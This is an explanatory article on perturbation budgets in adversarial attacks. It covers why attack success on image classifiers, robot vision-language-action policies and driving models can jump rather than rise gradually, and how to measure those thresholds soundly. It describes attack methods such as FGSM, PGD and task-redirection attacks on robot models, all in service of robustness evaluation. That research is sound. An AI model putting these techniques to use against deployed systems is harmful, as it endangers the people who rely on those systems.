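# Perturbation budget thresholds in adversarial attacks: why success can jump instead of rising gradually

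## What a perturbation budget is and what it means for attack success to jump

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning system produce a wrong output. The textbook case is a photograph whose pixels have changed so little that a person sees no difference, but an image classifier gives it a different label. To study such attacks in a controlled way, researchers cap the size of the alteration. This cap, the perturbation budget, is usually written ε (epsilon).

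Attacks succeed more often as the budget grows. On some systems the success rate climbs slowly, while on others it jumps from near 0% to near 100% within a small range of budgets. The most striking reports of such jumps involve systems that act over many steps, such as robot controllers. Jumps have several possible causes, some in the system under attack and some in how the experimenter scored or sampled the attack.

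### The budget, the goal and the attacker's access

The most common way to measure a perturbation is the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single input value. If δ is the list of changes, the attacker must keep

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon .$$

The rule does not limit how many values change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 values, and the attacker may change each of them by up to ε.

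Image budgets usually come in units of 1/255 because an ordinary digital image stores each value in 8 bits, which gives 256 brightness levels spaced 1/255 of the full range apart. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this precision to motivate the L-infinity limit. They argued that a sensible classifier should ignore changes smaller than one level, since the file format already discards them. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, call 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, the canonical budget in this literature. Papers use different scales, so their numbers are easy to misread. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, write ε = 20 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is 20/255. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on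 Neural Network Policies*, rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, and one of their budgets is 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, so saving the image in 8 bits erases the perturbation.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the L-infinity budget and related limits highly restrictive and a poor match for real threats. They defend using these limits because they are exact enough to compute with, and because a system that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

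A success rate at a given budget, such as 8/255, means little unless one knows what counted as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, while a targeted attack must cause a particular wrong output that the attacker chose beforehand. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so an attacker with perfect search never needs a larger budget for the untargeted goal. For robots, an untargeted attack may only have to make the robot fail its task. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) sets a much harder test, in which the robot must complete a different task of the attacker's choosing while it still receives the user's original instruction.

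An attack also depends on the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker knows the model and all its parameters, and can compute how the output responds to each input value. A black-box attacker, who lacks this knowledge, may query the model and observe its answers, or build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target.

### Two standard attacks

Most experiments on budgets use one of two white-box methods. Both use the loss L and its gradient. The loss measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer y, and the gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each input value would raise the loss.

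The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced, takes a single step. It computes the gradient once and moves every input value by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each. Whenever a step carries a value outside the budget, the projection Π puts it back at the edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give it as

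$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\!\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Trinh and colleagues, for instance, run ten steps of size ε/4. Without the projection, a value could move two and a half times as far as the budget allows. Targeted attacks use the same methods but step in the opposite direction, to lower the loss for the output the attacker wants.

On deep networks, neither FGSM nor PGD is guaranteed to find an adversarial example whenever one exists. FGSM has that guarantee for logistic regression, where the loss depends on the input only through a weighted sum, so one step in the right direction is the best possible attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) notes that FGSM is designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest possible perturbation. PGD searches more thoroughly, but Mądry and colleagues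 acknowledge that one can never be sure a given attack has found the worst input within the budget. When PGD fails at 4/255, either no adversarial example exists within that budget or the search missed it. To exclude the second possibility, the argument that follows assumes an ideal attacker that finds an adversarial example whenever one exists.

### Why a single input has no gradual curve

For a single input, a deterministic model and an ideal attacker, either some perturbation within the budget ε fools the model or none does. Any perturbation that fits within 3/255 also fits within 4/255, so once the attack works, it works at every larger budget. Success is therefore a step function of ε, zero up to some value and one from there on. That value is the input's minimal perturbation, which Bastani and colleagues define as the smallest ε at which the model stops being robust at that input.

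A linear classifier shows the step in numbers. It computes a weighted sum of the input values and picks a label by whether the sum comes out positive or negative. The best attack moves every value by ε against the sign of its weight, which shifts the sum by ε times the total of the absolute weights. The minimal perturbation is therefore

$$\epsilon^*(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\sum_i |w_i|} .$$

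If the sum is 2 and the absolute weights add up to 100, then ε\* is 0.02, or 5.1/255. With a budget of 5/255, the attacker can lower the sum to 0.04, so the label stays the same. With 6/255, the attacker can lower it to about −0.35, which flips the label. The sum falls at a constant rate as the budget grows, but the label changes only when the sum crosses zero.

So a gradual success curve can appear only when someone averages over cases that switch at different budgets. Bastani and colleagues write the attack success rate as the probability that an input's minimal perturbation is at most ε. In statistical terms, the curve is the cumulative distribution of the minimal perturbations. It is steep where many of them lie close together and flat where there are few. (Turned upside down, as the share of inputs that survive, it becomes the robustness curve, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends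 over a score at a single budget.)

Attack success on ten inputs rises gradually with the budget if their minimal perturbations are 1/255, 2/255 and so on up to 10/255. It jumps if all ten minimal perturbations lie strictly between 4/255 and 5/255.

| Budget | Success, thresholds spread from 1/255 to 10/255 | Success, thresholds all between 4/255 and 5/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 20% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 40% | 0% |
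| 5/255 | 50% | 100% |
| 8/255 | 80% | 100% |
| 10/255 | 100% | 100% |

The transition width, the range of budgets over which success rises from 10% to 90%, is 8/255 in the spread set and less than 1/255 in the clustered set. Each of the twenty inputs switches from failure to success in a single step, so individual inputs switch no more abruptly in the clustered set than in the spread set. Explaining a sudden jump therefore means explaining why different inputs have such similar minimal perturbations.

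Whether attack success jumps can depend on how the budget is measured. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) construct a set of points that all lie at the same straight-line distance from a curved boundary between two labels. When the budget is measured in straight-line distance, success jumps from zero to one at a single value. When it is measured in the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any one coordinate, success for the same points and classifier rises in steps, because the change needed to cross the boundary differs from point to point.

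The argument also applies only to deterministic models. If a model samples its output randomly, a single input has a probability of failure at each budget, and that probability can rise smoothly even without averaging over inputs.

### Systems that make many decisions

A classifier produces one output per input, while a robot, game-playing program or driving controller works in a loop. At each step, the system receives an observation of the world's current state, such as a camera image. A policy, usually a neural network in current work, turns the observation into an action. The action changes the state from which the next observation is taken. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that also takes a written instruction. The VLAs in Trinh and colleagues' study output seven numbers per step to move a robot arm and its gripper. An episode is one complete run, from the starting state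 to success, failure or the time limit.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the standard model of an attack on such a loop. The attacker may replace the observation with another one from a permitted set around it, for example everything within ε. It cannot touch the world. In their illustration a car plans its route from a satellite position reading. If the attacker shifts the reading, the car stays where it is, but it steers as if it were somewhere else, and it may hit a wall. In symbols, with state s, observation o(s), policy π and perturbation δ,

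$$a_t = \pi\big(o(s_t) + \delta_t\big), \qquad s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t), \qquad \|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon ,$$

where F stands for the laws of the environment. The perturbation enters the policy's input only, and the true state changes through the actions alone. Because those actions shape what the policy observes next, errors can feed back over an episode.

The budget here applies to each step separately, so studies that report the same ε may differ in how much they let the attacker do. An attacker who computes a new perturbation for every observation in a 300-step episode gets 300 of them, each at full size. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* allows only one perturbation, which stays the same at every step of every run. Other studies let the attacker act at only some steps.

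An ideal attacker also has to plan ahead, because the perturbation that most distorts the present action does not necessarily do the most harm by the end of the run. Zhang and colleagues define the optimal attacker for a fixed policy as the one that minimises the total reward over the run. At each state, this attacker considers both the immediate loss and the most harm it can still cause from the next state. An attack that runs PGD on each image separately does not plan ahead in this way.

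Attack success can be measured per decision or per episode. An attack succeeds on a decision if the policy picks a wrong action, or one that is off by more than some margin. It succeeds on an episode if the task fails or the attacker's own task gets done. A robot may recover from one badly wrong movement, but it may also fail through a long run of small deviations, none of which would count as an error by itself. Robot studies mostly report the episode rate, often over few episodes. Trinh and colleagues average over 50 episodes per cell, so one more failure moves the rate by two percentage points.

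The step-function argument also applies to episodes if the starting state is fixed and neither the policy nor the environment is random. Any sequence of perturbations that fits a smaller budget also fits a larger one, so each episode has its own minimal perturbation. This is not quite true when all runs share a single perturbation. The attacker then picks the perturbation that succeeds in the most episodes, and the best choice at a larger budget may fail in an episode where the old one succeeded. The total number of successes still cannot fall, but it can rise by several at once if the new perturbation succeeds in a whole group of episodes.

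### Four things that go by the name of a jump

The simplest kind of jump comes from clustered thresholds, where the minimal perturbations for many inputs or episodes fall within a narrow band, as in the right-hand column of the table. The steepness is then a property of this system on this set of cases, though it may reflect the cases more than the system. For example, fifty episodes of one task from nearly identical starting positions could cluster simply because they are nearly the same episode.

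*Sharp threshold phenomena in statistical physics* (Duminil-Copin, 2018) explains that a phase transition, in the strict sense used in physics, is a discontinuous change in behaviour as some parameter varies continuously, like water freezing as the temperature drops. The counterpart for finite systems is the sharp threshold. *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (Perkins, 2024) defines it using a sequence of ever larger systems. The threshold is sharp if the width of the transition, divided by the threshold, shrinks towards zero as the size grows, and coarse otherwise.

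Perkins's introductory example is a row of N coins, each of which lands heads with probability p. The chance that at least a third of them land heads rises from near zero to near one around p = 1/3, over a range of p proportional to 1/√N. With 100 coins, p has to increase by about 0.12, more than a third of the threshold value, to raise this chance from 10% to 90%. With 10,000 coins the increase is about 0.012, and with a million it is about 0.0012. By contrast, the chance that the first coin lands heads is p however many coins there are, so adding coins never makes its rise sharper. Perkins's rule of thumb is that thresholds are sharp unless a few coordinates or some small substructure essentially determine the outcome.

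*Scaling limits for the threshold window*, a 2014 paper on when such events flip, gives each coin a fixed random number between 0 and 1 and turns it to heads once p passes that number. For each draw of these numbers, the event flips from "no" to "yes" at one exact value of p, just as each input has one exact minimal perturbation size ε\*. A sharp threshold means that these flip points get closer together as N grows. For an attack, the budget would take the place of p, and the size N could be the number of input values or the number of steps in an episode. Showing a phase transition in this sense requires a series of systems of increasing size or a proof, so one steep curve from one robot is not enough.

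A pass/fail score can also jump when the underlying change is smooth. Suppose every extra 1/255 of budget pushes a gripper one more millimetre off course, and the gripper misses a cup's handle once it is more than 4.5 millimetres out. Every episode with that tolerance flips at 4.5/255. The thresholds do cluster and the jump in failures is real, but the policy's error grew by the same millimetre at each level. Detecting this requires recording a continuous quantity alongside the score. *BadWAM* (2026) reports the average distance between the actions with and without the attack alongside task success. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), which studies an attack that places a textured object in the scene and so has no pixel budget, measures how far the robot's path deviates, even in partly successful runs.

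Finally, an apparent jump may only reflect a gap between the tested budgets. Strong attacks on large policies require a lot of computation. Trinh and colleagues ran PGD at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 on one model, but only at 8/255 on another, where it required about ten times as much computation as FGSM. Doubling the budget between tests leaves wide ranges untested. On the spread set in the table, where success rises by an even ten points per brightness level, tests at 4/255 and 8/255 would return 40% and 80%, and a reader who saw only those two numbers might mistake the steady rise for a sudden collapse. If the results had been 5% and 95%, the transition could be almost 4/255 wide or a hundredth of that, and only tests at budgets in between could show which.

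## How the threshold is located and how the measurement can mislead

An experimenter can avoid gaps between test budgets by not fixing the budgets in advance. The alternative is to search for each input's minimal perturbation ε\* directly, which gives the whole robustness curve at once. With F(ε) as the cumulative distribution of these thresholds, the curve is

$$\rho(\epsilon) = 1 - F(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\epsilon^*(x_i) > \epsilon\big].$$

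The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy, because an input that the model already gets wrong has a minimal perturbation of zero. Göpfert and colleagues, who proposed robustness curves, plotted the share of failures instead of accuracy. They also defined a "margin curve", which counts an input as a failure only if the perturbation changes the model's answer. This curve starts at zero because it excludes errors the model makes without any attack.

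### Searching for the smallest perturbation

PGD is usually run with a fixed budget, so each run yields one point on the curve of success rate against budget. A minimum-norm attack varies the budget to search for the smallest perturbation that works on each input. *Adversarial Frontiers* introduces one, APGD-min, which estimates a starting budget from the gradient, shrinks it after each success, widens it after each failure and keeps the smallest successful perturbation. As Carlini and colleagues point out, sorting the inputs by the size of these perturbations is then enough to give the success rate at every budget.

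Each distance is only an upper bound on the true threshold. The attack found a perturbation of that size that works, but a better search might find a smaller one. The measured curve therefore lies on or above the true one.

Error in the measured thresholds can change the shape of the success curve as well as its position. Suppose every input has a true threshold of 4/255, and the attack overestimates it by 0% to 100%, depending on the input. The measured thresholds then range from 4/255 to 8/255, so a sharp jump in success looks like a gradual rise.

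The usual remedy is to run many attacks and keep the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each input. *AttackBench* (2024) did this with 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks in 815 experiments, and ranked each implementation by how close it came to these minima. *Adversarial Frontiers* calls the curve built from the minima the attack frontier. It is the lowest curve that a given pool of attacks can produce, but a new attack could lower it.

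### Thirty image classifiers over the whole curve

*Adversarial Frontiers* summarises each curve by the area under it, up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero:

$$\text{AUREC} = \int_0^{\epsilon_{\min}} \rho(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon .$$

A stronger attack gives a smaller area. An attack scores 100% on the study's optimality index if its curve coincides with the frontier.

For the frontier itself, the area equals the average minimal perturbation, so it does not measure steepness. A model whose inputs all break at 5.5/255 has the same area as one whose inputs break one by one at 1/255, 2/255 and so on to 10/255. Detecting a jump requires the curve or its transition width.

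The study measured 30 models built to resist attack, 20 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 10 for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes), on 1,000 images each. Its pool held seven minimum-norm attacks, three of which work in the L-infinity norm. Each attack could use up to 1,000 queries per run, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. The pool also included random restarts and runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong labels. A selection procedure used 17 of the models to assemble sets of attacks with total limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. The study then tested these sets on the other 13 models and compared them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the main public leaderboard, RobustBench, runs at a single perturbation budget.

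In the L-infinity norm, the sets averaged 99.29% on the optimality index with 4,000 queries and 99.57% with 12,000, so tripling the queries barely changed the curve. The largest set matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve on 10 of the 13 test models. At the leaderboard's budget, AutoAttack led by an average of 0.2 percentage points. For image classifiers under this norm, good attacks find nearly the same threshold, but they may all miss the same smaller perturbations. The pool contains only white-box gradient attacks, and by its own account, the study cannot faithfully evaluate models that hide or lack useful gradients.

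Rankings were much less stable. With perturbations measured by straight-line distance, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places as the budget varied. In the L-infinity norm, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places. The study observed only one pair of models in the L-infinity norm that changed order solely at budgets above the leaderboard's, which suggests that most changes in order happened at smaller budgets.

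*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already recommended plotting full curves of accuracy against budget and of accuracy against attack strength, meaning the number of steps or queries. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) reviewed 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences and found that 12 reported a single budget, another five tested at least two, and only five examined the range extensively.

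Risse and colleagues showed that the ranking of four training methods on CIFAR-10 changed with the budget. At 1/255, standard adversarial training (training on attacked images) had the lowest error, 38%. At 4/255, its error was 68%, while another method had the lowest, 57%. At 8/255, adversarial training was the worst of the four, with an error of 92%. The researchers also proved that for any two separate sets of budgets, it is possible to construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second.

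The curves from Risse and colleagues show one way a real cluster of thresholds can arise. On two datasets of small greyscale images, the slope changed at roughly the budget used in training. They suggest that training may push the decision boundary away from the images only until it is just past that budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports a similar drop for a classifier of handwritten digits. After adversarial training at ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, it kept 91% accuracy at 0.3 but only 15% at 0.4. A model trained in stages up to 0.4 still had 90% accuracy at 0.4, so the steep part of its curve had moved to a larger budget.

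### Locating the threshold for whole episodes

For a robot or a game-playing program, each test of a budget requires a full episode under attack, so the search has to use few tests. A sound measurement would go roughly as follows.

1. Run every starting state without a perturbation and keep those from which the system succeeds, using several random seeds if the policy or simulator is random. A start that fails anyway would count as an attack success at every budget.
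2. Test a few widely spaced budgets to find where outcomes change, then cover that range with a fine grid. Alternatively, bisect each episode's range by testing the middle and keeping the half in which the outcome flips. Seven halvings narrow a range of 32/255 to 0.25/255.
3. Use the same starts and seeds at every budget. Whenever a perturbation works at a smaller budget, try it again at the larger one, where it is still allowed.
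4. Fit a curve to the results and report both its 50% point and its transition width.
5. Resample the episodes with replacement many times and refit the curve each time. The spread of the refitted values gives an interval for each number. Statisticians call this the bootstrap.

A common choice for the fit is the logistic curve,

$$p(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\epsilon - \epsilon_{50})/s}},$$

where ε₅₀ is the budget at which half the attacks succeed and s sets the steepness. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 2s·ln 9, or about 4.4s.

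*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) used a similar method to locate thresholds for physical conditions rather than attacks. A scripted controller picked up and placed objects in simulation while friction, mass and six other conditions varied. Kim first spread 10,000 runs of one robot arm over the whole range of conditions, then concentrated 10,000 more where the success rate had been between 30% and 70%. Using 1,000 bootstrap rounds, Kim estimated the 50% success point as 0.492 for friction (95% interval 0.450 to 0.545) and 0.422 kg for mass (0.097 to 0.747 kg). Kim attributes the wide interval for mass to interactions between mass and the other conditions.

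A narrow interval around the 50% point does not mean a narrow transition. Kim's fitted equation for friction μ and mass m is

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{success}) = -1.469 + 3.691\mu - 0.419m - 1.400\mu m .$$

For a 0.1 kg object, the right-hand side rises by 3.55 per unit of friction, so going from 10% to 90% success takes 4.39/3.55, or about 1.24 units, which is more than the whole tested range of 0.05 to 1.2. Success therefore rises gradually, even though Kim's data locate the midpoint to within about 0.05.

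The same equation gives a 50% point at a friction of 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object (the paper's text gives 0.62 for the heavier one, which does not follow from its formula). A curve that pools light and heavy objects is therefore flatter than the curve for either. In an attack study, pooling tasks with different thresholds would likewise hide a sharp jump within each task, so it helps to also fit each task separately.

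Extra runs near the boundary also change the overall success rate. The arm succeeded in 33.3% of Kim's evenly spread runs and 63.9% of the concentrated ones, so the combined rate of 48.6% depends on how many runs of each kind were included. An attack study avoids this problem by adding budgets near the threshold and running the same episodes at each budget.

### Budgets between and below the tested ones

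Many sweeps double the budget at each step, so they don't show how steeply success rises between the tested budgets. In the 2020 study of large perturbations, a CIFAR-10 model kept 53% accuracy at 8/255, 18% at 16/255 and 1% at 32/255. The plot can also mislead if its horizontal axis gives each doubling the same space, because success that rises by a constant amount for each 1/255 of budget then appears to accelerate.

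McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, recommend spacing the budgets closely enough to give a smooth curve, and more closely wherever the curve shows a bump. They add that PGD's step size must be smaller than the gap between neighbouring budgets, or the attack is too coarse to distinguish them.

A grid of perturbation budgets can also start too high to show the threshold. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) attacked seven image classifiers on four sets of medical images at 2/255, 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. Across these budgets, white-box success stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% on the four convolutional networks (an older design that scans an image for local patterns) and between 99.5% and 100% on the three vision transformers (a newer design). Curl and colleagues conclude that attack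 success is "decoupled" from perturbation size, citing correlations close to zero.

The data do not support such a general conclusion. If the thresholds of nearly all images lie below 2/255, success has already reached its ceiling at every tested budget. The correlation between perturbation size and success would then be near zero, however steeply success rose between 0 and 2/255.

Saturation may not be the whole explanation either, because an attack may not have caused some of the recorded successes. The networks were trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, and Curl and colleagues did not train them further on medical images, so the networks may well have mislabelled many of these images before any attack. The success rate counted every misclassified image, and the paper gives no rate at a budget of zero.

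The transferred attacks, which were built on one network and tried on another, help separate the two explanations. Their success on the convolutional networks was also nearly flat, at 75.5% to 79.0%, well below 100%. Ordinary error would produce such a plateau because it does not depend on the budget. But it cannot explain all the results, because white-box attacks on the same four networks scored at least 14 points higher with the same ordinary error. The results most likely combine a real attack effect that had already saturated at 2/255 with an unknown share of images that the networks got wrong anyway. Testing unperturbed images and a few budgets below 2/255 would show how much each contributes.

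### Rounding

Saving an attacked image in 8 bits discards fractions of a brightness level, which can lower the attack's success rate. *DMS* (2024) reduces this loss by using the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down.

Rounding pixel values to the nearest level can also create a jump. In a sweep with steps of a tenth of a level, every change at budgets up to 0.4/255 rounds to zero, so the saved image is identical to the original. At 0.6/255, every pixel that moved by the full budget changes by one whole level, which is more than the nominal budget allows. The real perturbation therefore jumps from zero to 1/255 between two neighbouring test points, and the success rate may jump too.

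If the attacker must deliver an ordinary image file and stay strictly within the budget, budgets of 4.2/255 and 4.9/255 permit the same files, so experiments on such files cannot resolve a transition narrower than one brightness level.

### Attacks that fall short of their budget

A weak attack makes the threshold look higher than it is. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) tested a new attack at L-infinity budgets where the best attack left roughly half the images correctly classified. The new attack cut accuracy by between 0.1% and 14.0% more, depending on the case. The steeper the accuracy curve, the less such a difference moves the threshold. A 14-point difference shifts the curve by almost three brightness levels where accuracy falls five points per level, but by only a small fraction of a level where accuracy drops almost vertically. The choice of attack matters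 for robot policies too, since one-step and multi-step attacks on the VLA OpenVLA-OFT give different results.

Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, offer a likely reason why attacks disagree. Two images may both count as broken at 8/255 even though one has many successful perturbations within that budget and the other has very few. Their test for the L-infinity norm starts from a random perturbation that moves every value up or down by the full budget. It then frees more and more randomly chosen values until PGD can fool the model by changing only those. The fewer values it has to free, the more plentiful the successful perturbations.

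By this measure, most supposed defences that strong attacks had broken did not reduce the number of successful perturbations. Among the strongest models, Olivier and Raj found that many gains in accuracy under attack came from removing the last few successful perturbations around images that were already almost safe. Weak attacks usually miss these last few perturbations, which strong attacks can find. A weak attack's threshold therefore probably marks the budget at which successful perturbations become common, which can be well above the budget at which the first one appears.

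PGD's settings can also cap the perturbation below the stated budget. If the attack starts from the original image and takes ten steps of 1/255, no value can move by more than 10/255. The attack is then identical at budgets of 16/255 and 32/255, and the curve goes flat for a reason unrelated to the model. Making the step a fixed fraction of the budget, as Trinh and colleagues do, avoids this.

Some of these failures are visible in the results. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on voting technology, reports a network whose accuracy under attack was zero at a budget of 64/255 but 45.3% at 255/255. The larger budget allows every possible image, including all those the smaller one allows, so accuracy can only have risen because the attack got worse. Carlini and colleagues recommend increasing the budget until attack success reaches 100%, which an unlimited attacker can always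 achieve by turning the image into one of another class. If the curve levels off below 100%, the attack is missing adversarial images that exist.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) turns such signs into automatic checks on individual runs. One flags attacks that reached a successful perturbation but returned an unsuccessful one. Another flags runs that stopped while the loss was still improving, and a third flags attacks that fail even with no budget limit. Each of these faults makes the measured threshold too high.

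### The definition of failure

For systems that act in the world, experimenters must decide how bad an outcome has to be to count as a failure. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) measured how much this decision matters for Alpamayo1 and Alpamayo1.5, two driving models from NVIDIA. Their attack scrambled letters, word order and capitals in the models' text input, so it has no pixel budget. In 50 simulated drives, they counted an attack as successful if it increased the car's distance from a reference path by more than a cut-off amount for at least four consecutive time steps.

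| Extra deviation needed to count as a success | Alpamayo1 | Alpamayo1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 72% | 48% |
| 1.0 m | 58% | 34% |
| 1.5 m | 50% | 30% |
| 2.0 m | 44% | 26% |
| 3.0 m | 32% | 20% |

The same drives give 72% or 32%, depending on the cut-off. Teymoorianfard and colleagues use 0.5 m by default because small deviations can grow later in a drive, and they recommend reporting such thresholds.

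The success rate declines steadily down each column because the cars' deviations covered the whole range from 0.5 m to 3 m. If the cars had either stayed on course or left it completely, the success rate would hardly depend on where the cut-off lay in that range. A budget study can test a suspected jump in the same way, by repeating the analysis with several cut-offs. If the jump stays at nearly the same budget, the system's behaviour changes abruptly there. If the jump shifts as the cut-off rises, the damage is growing continuously and the cut-off determines where the jump appears.

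Suppose the deviation in each episode grows in proportion to the budget, at a rate aᵢ that differs between episodes. With a cut-off of c metres, episode i fails at ε\*ᵢ = c/aᵢ. Doubling c doubles every threshold, the 50% point and the transition width, so the curve's steepness relative to its threshold does not change. If the deviation grows faster than in proportion to the budget, doubling c less than doubles the thresholds.

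The time requirement can affect the measured success rate as much as the distance requirement. Requiring success for eleven consecutive steps instead of one lowered the attack success rate on Alpamayo1 only from 76% to 68% for the position goal. The same change lowered the rate from 44% to zero when the goal was to make the model write more than 25% extra reasoning text. Scores that accept only one exact output depend even more on the success rule.

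McCoppin and colleagues deliberately build a cut-off into their summary score. The score gives a classifier no credit at budgets where its accuracy falls below a minimum useful level, since a mail sorter that makes too many errors, for example, saves no work. This is reasonable for deciding whether to use a system. But with a minimum of 50%, the credited performance drops from 50% to zero at a single budget, even if accuracy itself declines smoothly.

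### How much fifty episodes can show

An attack that fails in all 50 episodes at some budget could still have a true success rate of nearly 6%. If the true rate is p, the probability of 50 failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which stays above 5% for every p up to 5.8%. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same 95% confidence takes 299 episodes without a success.

Rates in the middle are even less certain. With 25 successes in 50 episodes, the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 64%, so a few such points cannot establish the shape of a curve. It is easier to show that a rate is near 0% or 100%. For example, 29 independent episodes without a success are enough to show that a rate is below 10%. Results of 0 out of 50 at 4/255 and 50 out of 50 at 8/255 are therefore good evidence that the transition width is less than 4/255.

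Standard software can give a misleading transition width when every attack fails at one budget and every attack succeeds at the next. A logistic curve then fits better the steeper it gets, so the estimated width shrinks towards zero. The bootstrap does not help, because resampling 50 failures always gives 50 failures and an interval of zero width. It is more accurate to report the gap between the two budgets as an upper limit on the transition width.

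These calculations also assume independent episodes, but episodes of the same task that start from similar positions tend to fail together. A standard correction divides the number of episodes by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of episodes per task and r is the correlation between outcomes within a task. Fifty episodes spread over five tasks, with a correlation of 0.5, count as about nine independent ones. No successes in nine episodes would be compatible with a true rate of 28%. The bootstrap should then resample whole tasks, because resampling single episodes treats correlated outcomes as independent. If all runs use the same perturbation, the result also depends on which perturbation the search happened to find, and the experimenter has to repeat the search to learn how much the result varies.

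## Mathematical results for a single decision

Attack success jumps when many inputs have minimal perturbations of similar size. For a single decision by a simple classifier, one can calculate how similar these sizes are, and several theorems extend part of this result to every possible classifier.

### The curve for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the minimal L-infinity perturbation is the margin |w·x + b| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, derive a general formula that also covers other ways of measuring the budget:

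$$\epsilon^*_p(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1 .$$

For an L-infinity budget, q is 1. For an L2 (straight-line distance) budget, q is 2, and the denominator is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In both cases the denominator is the same for every input, so the success curve has the same shape as the distribution of margins.

Take two classes of images with d pixels each. Measured from mid-grey, every pixel has an average brightness of +m in one class and −m in the other, plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. The best classifier adds up the pixels and goes by the sign of the total. In an image of the brighter class, the average over all pixels varies around m with a standard deviation of only s/√d, because the noise in different pixels largely cancels out. The best attack darkens every pixel by ε,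 which lowers this average by ε. The classifier therefore keeps the right answer if the average was above ε to begin with. The share of images that survive is

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}\,(m - \epsilon)}{s}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, derives the same curve for s = 1.

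Half of the images fail at ε = m, however many pixels they have. The transition width is 2.56·s/√d, so as d grows, the width shrinks towards zero while the threshold stays at m. This makes it a phase transition in the strict sense. With m = 8/255 and noise of half the brightness range (s = 0.5), the width is 5.9/255 for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) and 0.84/255 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image (d = 150,528).

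The cancellation requires independent noise. Suppose instead that every pair of pixels has the same positive correlation r, as when a change in lighting brightens the whole picture. Part of the noise then never averages out, and the width becomes

$$2.56\, s\,\sqrt{\frac{1 + (d-1)\,r}{d}} \;\longrightarrow\; 2.56\, s\sqrt{r} \quad \text{as } d \text{ grows.}$$

| Correlation between pixels | Width, 3,072 values | Width, 150,528 values | Width in the limit |
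|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9/255 | 0.84/255 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 6.7/255 | 3.4/255 | 3.3/255 |
| 0.001 | 11.9/255 | 10.4/255 | 10.3/255 |

A correlation of 0.001 is enough to keep the transition wider than the threshold of 8/255, and any positive correlation rules out a phase transition in the strict sense. Shared variation has this effect only when it resembles the difference between the classes. If one class were brighter in half of its pixels and darker in the other half, the classifier would subtract one half from the other, the variation in lighting would cancel, and the width would again shrink as d grows.

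A second limitation applies with or without correlation. For any linear classifier whose margins follow a bell curve, the transition width divided by the threshold is 2.56/z, where Φ(z) is the classifier's accuracy without an attack. At 99% accuracy, z is 2.33, so the width is 1.1 times the threshold. At 99.9%, it is still 0.83 times the threshold. The independent-noise example with 150,528 values reaches a ratio of 0.1 only because the task is so easy that the classifier would get fewer than one clean image in 10¹³⁰ wrong. Real image classifiers make far more errors, so if their curves are steep, their margins must cluster more tightly than a bell curve with the same error rate would allow.

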